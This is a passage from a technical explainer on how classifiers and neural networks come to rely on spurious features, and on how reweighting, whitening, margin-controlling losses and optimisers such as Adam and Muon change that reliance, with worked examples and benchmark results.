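The third phase resembles the fading gradients of the linear classifier, but the second phase does not. A linear classifier adds to each weight at a rate that does not depend on the weight's size, so an early lead is not multiplied. On the four points with B = 1, the invariant weight is also ahead from the first step.

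The minority share, 1 − p, is assumed to be much smaller than 1/ln d, so it vanishes as the dimension d grows. This assumption matters only in the third phase, when the spurious weights keep growing until the average margin reaches the full log-odds. If the minority is large enough, the network reaches that point during training, the spurious weights start to shrink, and the XOR weights are suppressed less.

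LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this in simulations with 100 inputs. When the minority was large enough, several hidden units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Other units kept the spurious feature, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

They also solve an idealised model with a single hidden unit. Once the spurious weight has settled, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

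2p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p))

This gives the time at which the XOR weight overtakes the spurious weight. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, that time is about 18 at p = 0.9, 84 at p = 0.99 and 570 at p = 0.999, where one unit of time is 1/η steps of size η. The time grows a little more slowly than one over the minority share. The agreement rate has a far larger effect on how long a linear classifier takes to reach a small weight ratio, but overtaking the spurious weight requires only a ratio of 1.

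The proof of the main theorem follows training for about ln d/η steps. When the minority share vanishes, the idealised model predicts an overtaking time longer than that, so the theorem is compatible with a later return to the XOR rule. Nobody has proved that the full network returns to it.

### More data instead of more time

In the linear theory, what reduces the spurious share is training time. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a theory in which it is the number of training examples, N. They treat learning as compression. To describe the labels of a dataset, one can first describe a model and then the labels that the model leaves uncertain. The total length is

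length of the model + N · (average loss per example)

with both terms in bits. The theory predicts that a network will behave like the model with the shortest total. A shortcut is short to describe but wastes some bits on every example, so it wins on small datasets. The more complex invariant feature wins once N exceeds its extra length divided by the bits that the shortcut wastes per example.

For instance, suppose the invariant feature is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time requires 0.47 extra bits per example, so the switch comes at about 2,100 examples. A shortcut that is right 99% of the time requires 0.08 extra bits per example, and the switch comes at about 12,400.

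Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits. To estimate the length of a model, they trained networks on increasing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss before the network had mastered that feature. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then compared the dataset size at which the theory predicts a switch with the size at which ordinary networks changed their main feature, and found a correlation of 0.976 across the tasks. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually.

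The agreement is impressive, though the predictions are based on networks' learning curves and not on the data alone. So the theory explains how networks come to rely on one feature over another better than it explains why a given feature is hard for them to learn.

More data can also make a network rely less on the invariant feature. In a second set of tasks, each image carried a small watermark from a bank of patterns that differed between environments. A network that memorised the patterns could predict the training labels more accurately than one that used only the digit. With little data, the networks didn't learn the patterns. With more data they relied on the digit, and with still more they relied on the watermark. A larger bank of patterns delayed this last shift, as expected. This is a version of the linear case in which the invariant feature is imperfect and the classifier can predict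 the training labels better by using something else.

The compression theory doesn't explain the four-point result. Both features in that example are equally easy to describe, so the theory predicts that the invariant feature dominates almost immediately for any p below 1. This is correct in the limit, but the theory doesn't account for the weight that remains on the spurious feature after any feasible amount of training.

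### Why a return is not guaranteed

The guarantee for linear classifiers depends on their exponential loss being convex. Training on separable data therefore converges to the same direction from any starting point, and an early mistake can only delay convergence. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Two networks can both fit the training data but use different features, and what a network learns first may affect which solution it reaches.

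Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, study two-layer networks that start with small weights and follow gradient flow. Early in training, the hidden units cluster around a few directions. On datasets with an XOR-like pattern, longer training then worsens the bias towards simple features. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions, and their experiments on images support this.

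Training noise may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models each training example as a player in a game and concludes that full-batch gradient descent favours shortcuts in the long run, while small random batches favour invariant features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learned the shortcut first even with random batches, but their theorem covers only a limited training time. The game-theoretic result also assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two kinds of feature.

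The activation function can change which feature a network uses. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which could be used to identify the class in training. With ReLU units, the networks used only the digit, and their accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when the digit was random at test time.

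Teney and colleagues then searched for better activation functions. They represented the function by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, trained a fresh network with it, and adjusted the points to improve accuracy on separate validation images. When only one feature, the photograph or the digit, was informative in the validation images, the search found a function that shifted new networks towards that feature. Simplicity bias therefore depends partly on the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent. But the search needed images in which only the desired feature was informative, and these are not available when the shortcut is unknown.

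The shift was also incomplete. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on collages where only the photograph was informative, and with enough training the networks again relied mainly on the digit. Neither feature conflicted with the label in any training collage, so nothing in the data discouraged reliance on the digit.

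## Which changes to the data, the loss or the optimiser reduce the reliance?

Most of the usual remedies work on the four-point dataset. Balancing the two groups or whitening the inputs keeps the spurious weight at zero throughout training. Dividing the gradient by the loss brings the weight ratio down to 0.01 by time 110, which otherwise takes until about time 10^48. But the four points contain only a statistical skew. The example with hidden animals is a harder test, because its training set has no hidden animal on the unusual ground and the max-margin classifier has a weight ratio of 0.5. Several remedies that work on the four points leave that ratio unchanged.

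The table gives calculated values of w_sp/w_inv for both datasets. The four points have p = 0.9 and B = 1. The second dataset has B = 3 and 1,000 photographs: 940 animals in full view on the usual ground, 50 hidden animals on the usual ground and 10 animals in full view on the unusual ground.

| Remedy | Four points | Hidden animals, in the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | falls to 0.01 at about t = 10^48 | 0.5 |
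| Equal total weight for both groups | 0 from the start | 0.5 |
| The same weights with a polynomial loss | 0 from the start | 0.08 |
| Whitened inputs | 0 from the start | 0.5 |
| Minority margins four times as large | tends to −0.6 | 0 |
| Every margin pushed towards 1 | 0 from t = 13.6 | 3 |
| Gradient divided by the loss | falls to 0.01 at t = 110 | 0.5 |
| Sign descent | falls to 0.01 at t = 110 | 0.5 |

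### Balancing and reweighting

If both groups have the same number of training points, p is 0.5 and the spurious weight stays at zero. Multiplying the loss of each minority point by p/(1 − p) has the same effect on the gradient. At p = 0.9 the correct multiplier is 9. A multiplier of 3 acts like an agreement rate of 0.75 and leaves a final spurious weight of 0.55, while a multiplier of 81 acts like an agreement rate of 0.1 and takes the weight to −1.10. Reweighting also requires knowing which points belong to the minority.

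Reweighting the training points does not reduce the max-margin classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, note that giving a point a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times, and duplicates do not change the max-margin classifier.

Discarding majority points is different because it can remove constraints. Puli and colleagues point out that subsampling can therefore produce a classifier that relies less on the spurious feature, but that overfits more because the dataset is smaller. In the example, if 10 of the 990 majority photographs are kept, there is about a 60% chance that none of them contains a hidden animal, and the max-margin classifier then puts no weight on the ground. Otherwise, a hidden animal remains and the ratio is still 0.5. In both cases,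 the classifier learns from 20 photographs instead of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure of reweighting to the exponential tail of the usual losses. They propose a loss that falls like a power of the margin m once m exceeds a threshold β:

1/(m − β + 1)^α

For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent on this loss provably converges to the direction that minimises the weighted sum of 1/m^α over the training points, so the weights affect the limit. With α = 1 and the minority's loss multiplied by 99 to give both groups equal total weight, the ratio for the hidden animals falls from 0.5 to 0.08. A multiplier of 174 would bring the ratio to zero.

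The polynomial loss has a drawback that the four-point dataset makes visible. Without reweighting, the majority margin a and the minority margin b approach a fixed proportion when B = 1:

a/b = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(α + 2))

For p = 0.9 and α = 1, this is 2.08, which gives a weight ratio of 0.35. With the polynomial loss, unlike the exponential loss, group sizes continue to affect the classifier however long training runs, so the groups need the right weights.

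The right multiplier is not always obvious. Wang and colleagues analyse a dataset with many more dimensions than points, in which one class outnumbers the other by τ to 1. They prove that the polynomial loss with α = 1 reaches a low test error if the multiplier is about τ³, whereas the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 under severe imbalance. The cube appears because training points in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so fitting one hardly helps to fit the others. In the four-point dataset, fitting one minority photograph fits them all, so a multiplier of 9³ = 729 would overcorrect, giving a ratio of −0.62.

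They also trained neural networks without regularisation, continuing past the point where every training image was classified correctly. One task was to recognise hair colour in 2% of the CelebA photographs of celebrities, where the four combinations of hair colour and gender had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. Reweighting raised the accuracy of networks trained with the polynomial loss, and squaring the weights raised it further, but reweighting hardly changed the accuracy of networks trained with cross-entropy (the logistic loss for any number of classes). On this task and an imbalanced cat-and-dog task, the reweighted polynomial loss gave up to 9 percentage points higher accuracy than reweighted cross-entropy. Cross-entropy with subsampling also did well. Stopping training early helped with both losses, as the linear theory would suggest, because weights on a loss with an exponential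 tail affect the classifier only before training reaches its limit.

### Whitening

*Whitening* transforms the inputs so that they have mean zero and unit variance and are uncorrelated. It needs no group labels. On the four-point dataset it removes the spurious component from the very first step, which would otherwise go in this direction:

(1, (2p − 1)B)

Because x_inv equals the label, this vector is also the first column of the covariance matrix C of the inputs, so C⁻¹ times the vector is (1, 0). A step on whitened inputs moves the original weights in that direction. All four points then have equal margins, so the next step has the same direction. The spurious weight stays at zero, and the invariant weight is ln(1 + t) under exponential loss.

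The argument holds for any p, B and number of other features, as long as C has an inverse, meaning that no input is an exact linear combination of the others. This condition fails at p = 1, where the ground is an exact multiple of the shape, so whitening cannot separate them. The argument covers the sample of 1,000 points with fifteen spurious features, where the ordinary max-margin classifier never stops using those features.

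*Standardisation*, which rescales each input to unit variance without removing the correlations, reduces the reliance much less. It only sets B to 1, so the slow decay remains.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows how whitening changes the classifier reached in the limit. The ordinary max-margin classifier minimises the norm of its weights, which favours directions with a large variance because a small weight along them can produce a large margin. After whitening, the classifier minimises the average squared margin, still subject to every margin being at least 1. If some classifier can give every point a margin of exactly 1, that classifier is the solution.

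This also explains why whitening fails on the hidden animals. The weights 0.4 and 0.2 give the three kinds of photograph margins of 1, 1 and 2.2. No other weights that satisfy the constraints reduce any of these margins, so whitening does not change the solution.

The theorem of Holstege and colleagues concerns noisy features. The core feature has mean y and the spurious feature has mean ±γ, with noise of standard deviation σ relative to the feature's size in both cases. There are also q coordinates of pure noise, with q larger than the number of training points n. As both numbers grow in proportion, the spurious contribution of the whitened classifier, relative to the core contribution, tends to

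(2p − 1)σ² / (1 + σ² − (2p − 1)²)

With σ = 0.1 this is 0.02 at p = 0.9 and 0.20 at p = 0.99. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9 it is 0.59. Some reliance remains because the core feature is imperfect, so the spurious feature adds information.

This expression does not depend on the scale γ, so whitening helps when the spurious feature is large. But whitening also enlarges a very small spurious feature, which an ordinary max-margin classifier would almost ignore, to the same variance as the core feature.

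Whitening also enlarges noise. By the theorem, the noise coordinates add a random amount to each test output, with variance proportional to 1/(q/n − 1). For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the standard deviation of this amount is 0.10 when q is twice n but 0.99 when q exceeds n by 1%, which is as large as the core contribution. Holstege and colleagues saw the resulting loss of accuracy in simulations when q was close to n. Their practical version of whitening therefore uses a *shrinkage* estimate of the covariance matrix, which adjusts the estimated variances to reduce sampling error.

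Whitening was tested on *linear probes*, linear classifiers trained on the internal features of a neural network. The measure was *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and spurious feature. On Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 of 4,795 images, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. It also helped on CelebA, but gave no significant gain on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words usually accompany the label "contradiction".

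They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, or that the task may need them. When added to three methods that already reduce spurious reliance, whitening improved two of them on Waterbirds, slightly lowered the third's accuracy on MultiNLI, and otherwise had mostly insignificant effects. They acknowledge that whitening does not address the other causes of spurious reliance that Nagarajan and colleagues identified, as the hidden animals show.

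### Losses that set the margins

A different approach is to demand a larger margin from minority points. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three adjustments in their *vector-scaling loss*:

ω · ln(1 + exp(ι − Δ · margin))

The loss gives each group its own weight ω, additive term ι and multiplier Δ. One can prove that, on separable data, only Δ affects the limit of training. If Δ is 1 for the majority and 1/δ for the minority, the limit is the least-norm classifier that gives majority points a margin of at least 1 and minority points at least δ.

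In the example with hidden animals, raising δ from 1 to 4 reduces the spurious weight in the limit from 0.2 to 0. The right value is 4 because the invariant feature is four times as large for the minority animals, which are all in full view, as for the hidden animals.

The same adjustment does harm on the four points. With B = 1, the limiting weight ratio is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), so for any δ above 1 the classifier ends up treating each ground as evidence against the class it usually appears with. For δ = 2 and p = 0.9, the weight ratio under exponential loss starts at 0.89, compared with 0.80 without the adjustment, then crosses zero at t = 680 and tends to −1/3. Larger required margins therefore suit a geometric skew, and example weights suit a purely statistical one.

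Kini and colleagues describe the general effect behind the higher starting ratio. Reducing Δ for the minority also reduces the minority's gradient, so the adjustment initially favours the majority. They compensate with ι, which under exponential loss has exactly the same effect as a larger weight ω. This speeds up training without changing the limit.

In the Waterbirds experiment, each group's Δ was the ratio of its size to the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3. This makes the target margin for the smallest group about 3.4 times that for the largest. After 300 passes through the data, average worst-group accuracy over ten runs was as follows:

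| Loss | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 68.1% |
| Additive adjustment only | 70.1% |
| Multiplicative adjustment only | 75.4% |
| Both | 76.7% |

The last two rows differ by less than the variation between runs, so most of the gain seems to come from the multiplier, as the theorem predicts. Combining the multiplier with *distributionally robust optimisation*, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, gave 79.9%. All these methods need group labels for the training data.

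Puli and colleagues avoid that requirement by encouraging equal margins on all points, as their theorem on equal margins suggests. They call this *margin control* and tried four losses:

- One follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin u, and then rises as its mirror image.
- Another multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, before applying the logistic loss. With a temperature setting T, its lowest value comes at a margin of 1.278T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the largest value that enters the logistic loss.)
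- The third adds a penalty of λ ln(1 + h(x)²), where h(x) is the classifier's output.
- The last adds λh(x)², a penalty that *Gradient Starvation* had introduced under the name *spectral decoupling*.

The mirror-image loss has a simple solution on the four points with B = 1. Each group's margin grows as under logistic loss until it reaches u, and then stays there. The majority gets there first. The minority arrives at

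t = (u + exp(u) − 1) / (2(1 − p))

and from then on the spurious weight is exactly zero. For u = 1 and p = 0.9 this takes 13.6 units of time, and at p = 0.99 it takes ten times as long. Holstege and colleagues show that the last of the four losses is closely related to whitening: on centred data, it is the same as logistic regression on whitened inputs with a penalty on the squared weights.

Equal margins are a poor target when the invariant feature varies in strength. The shape feature is a quarter as strong for a hidden animal as for one in full view, but the ground feature is equally strong in every photograph, so the ground is better suited to producing equal margins. On the hidden-animals dataset, training with the mirror-image loss at u = 1 ends with weights of about 0.08 on the shape and 0.23 on the ground. The resulting classifier misclassifies the ten minority training photographs,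 which ordinary training would eventually get right. A larger u makes the result less extreme.

Real images are presumably more like the hidden animals than the four points in this respect, yet margin control did well in experiments. Puli and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups. They compared it with ordinary training and with two methods that first train an ordinary network to guess which points belong to the minority. Just Train Twice then gives those points more weight, while Correct-n-Contrast makes the representations of the two groups more alike.

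| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 67.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Margin control, four losses | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

These figures are for tuning without group labels. When the validation data had group labels, the advantage over the two-stage methods mostly disappeared on CivilComments and shrank on CelebA, but margin control still beat ordinary training on every dataset. Each figure averages only two runs, so small differences between the four losses mean little.

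### Following the same path faster

Dividing the gradient by the loss removes the cause of the logarithmic decay on the four points. The weights still follow the same path, but the invariant weight now grows at a constant rate of 1 because its gradient equals the loss. After time t the invariant weight is simply t, and the weight ratio is about

ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2t)

The ratio reaches 0.01 at t = 110 when p = 0.9 and at t = 230 when p = 0.99. Under ordinary gradient flow with p = 0.99, it reaches 0.01 at about t = 10^100.

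Dividing the gradient by the loss is the same as running gradient flow on ln L. A program would need to compute ln L directly, because by t = 110 the loss is about 10^−48, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Similar step sizes speed up convergence to the max-margin direction on other separable datasets. Nacson and colleagues proved this for steps that grow more slowly, and Ji and Telgarsky later obtained a faster rate with steps that end up growing exponentially. They note that people rarely use such steps in practice, and that it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to deep learning. Faster convergence also doesn't reduce the reliance if the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature. For the hidden animals, the classifier would only reach the ratio of 0.5 sooner.

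A large constant step size can increase the reliance on the four points. With exponential loss, p = 0.9 and a step size of 10, the first step gives w_inv = 10 and w_sp = 8, which puts w_sp far above its balance point of 1.10. The minority gradients then reduce w_sp, but they are tiny. After 100 steps, or t = 1,000, the ratio w_sp/w_inv is still 0.54, compared with 0.17 under gradient flow.

Large learning rates seem to help in neural networks. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports this benefit, and Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay moved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points. Their best ordinary network used high values of both. They suggest that these settings make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing, which imitates margin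 control. As evidence, they show that this network had a loss of about 0.4 on both groups, whereas a lower learning rate gave a higher loss on the minority. The explanation is plausible, but their comparison changes the learning rate and weight decay together, so it does not show which one matters.

### Sign descent and Adam

*Adam*, the standard optimiser for many networks, divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. Without the averaging, it becomes *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction.

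On the four points, sign descent initially raises both weights at a rate of 1. The spurious weight stops at its balance point, and the invariant weight continues:

w_inv = t

w_sp = the smaller of t and ln(p/(1 − p))/(2B)

With B = 1 and p = 0.9, the weight ratio under sign descent is 1 until t = 1.10 and then falls like 1.10/t. It reaches 0.01 at t = 110, as it does when the gradient is divided by the loss. With finite steps, the spurious weight would oscillate around the balance point. Early reliance is greater than under gradient flow, where the ratio starts at 0.80. The difference is larger at p = 0.6, because gradient flow starts at 0.20 and sign descent still starts at 1.

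The size B of the spurious feature determines whether gradient flow or sign descent relies on it more at first. Under gradient flow, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight starts at B(2p − 1), while under sign descent it starts at 1 for every B. Sign descent therefore relies on the spurious feature less at the start if B exceeds 1/(2p − 1), which is 1.25 at p = 0.9, and more if B is smaller. At p = 0.9, the ratio under gradient flow starts at 2.4 for B = 3 and at 0.08 for B = 0.1. In the second case, the ratio under sign descent is more than twelve times as large.

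Adam can also have a different limit from gradient descent. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that on separable data, a linear classifier trained with Adam converges to the separating classifier whose largest weight is as small as possible. The two limits are the same for the four points and the hidden animals, but differ for the fifteen spurious features in a sample of 1,000. If the fifteen spurious weights are equal, each is 0.2 times the invariant weight in the limit of gradient descent, but equal to it in the limit of Adam. This is because Adam's limit minimises only the largest weight, so the smaller weights can increase without penalty as long as they don't exceed it.

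Vasudeva and colleagues found that neural networks trained with Adam relied less on spurious features than those trained with stochastic gradient descent. Their theory covers a two-layer network and a dataset with one cluster of points in one class and two in the other. A straight boundary on the first coordinate separates most of the points, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. They prove that, with unlimited data and a linear loss, gradient flow learns the straight boundary and sign descent learns a bent one. In one simulation on this dataset, Adam was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate.

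The differences were larger on datasets with a spurious feature:

- In one task, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. After the patches swapped colours at test time, a network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and one trained with Adam scored 86%.
- In another, each image combined a photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten digit that matched the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam.
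- In a third, the core feature was a staircase function of eight inputs and the spurious feature was a single input that was correlated with the label. Test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam.

Adam can still fail badly, as in the second result. But retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam, so both networks already contained much of the information needed to classify the photographs.

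Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. These comparisons are less convincing because Vasudeva and colleagues did not tune the two optimisers equally. On the image datasets, they used one setting from earlier work for SGD but chose among several learning rates and weight decays for Adam. Puli and colleagues found that learning rate and weight decay had a large effect on CelebA, which suggests that the unequal tuning could account for part of the difference.

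### Does the simplicity bias of SGD hurt?

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, dispute the view that SGD's preference for simple features is a disadvantage whenever spurious features are present. They study Muon, a newer optimiser that has become popular for its speed. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts each update to be equally strong in every direction where the gradient is nonzero. Sign descent similarly gives every weight with a nonzero gradient an update of the same size.

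Earlier proofs show that gradient flow in deep linear networks learns the components of a task one after another, starting with the strongest, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. Learning in order of strength is an advantage if the invariant feature is the strongest component, because the network then learns that feature before much else.

One experiment compared optimisers on handwritten digits. Each training image also had one bright pixel, whose position always identified the digit. A small convolutional network was trained with each optimiser, using the best learning rate found for it, and then tested on digits without the pixel. At the default brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam. When the pixel was made brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

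The linear classifier gives the same pattern. Both features always predict the label in these training images, which corresponds to p = 1. The spurious feature contributes B² times as much to the output as the invariant one under gradient flow, and B times as much under sign descent. Gradient flow therefore relies on the spurious feature less than sign descent does if B is below 1, and more if B is above 1. This could also explain why Adam did better with the coloured patches, if the patch was a strong feature for that network. This is only an analogy, because a pixel's brightness is not the same as its strength inside a convolutional network.

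The digit experiment has two limits of its own. The spurious pixel always matches the label in training, so nothing forces a network to stop relying on it. Comparing peak accuracies also assumes that someone knows when to stop training, which would require test images without the pixel.

Dragutinović and colleagues give a further argument for simplicity bias, from an experiment without spurious features. They trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and tested them on steps of −2. The network trained with SGD handled the new step almost as well as a step of 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly, because it had learned the steps more separately and so had not found the rule that connects them.

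Vasudeva and colleagues also accept that simplicity bias can be useful, though only in the sense of improving accuracy on data like the training data. The remaining disagreement is about which case is typical when a spurious feature is present. Adam does better on their benchmarks, but most of these were chosen because ordinary training is known to fail on them, so they probably over-represent strong spurious features.
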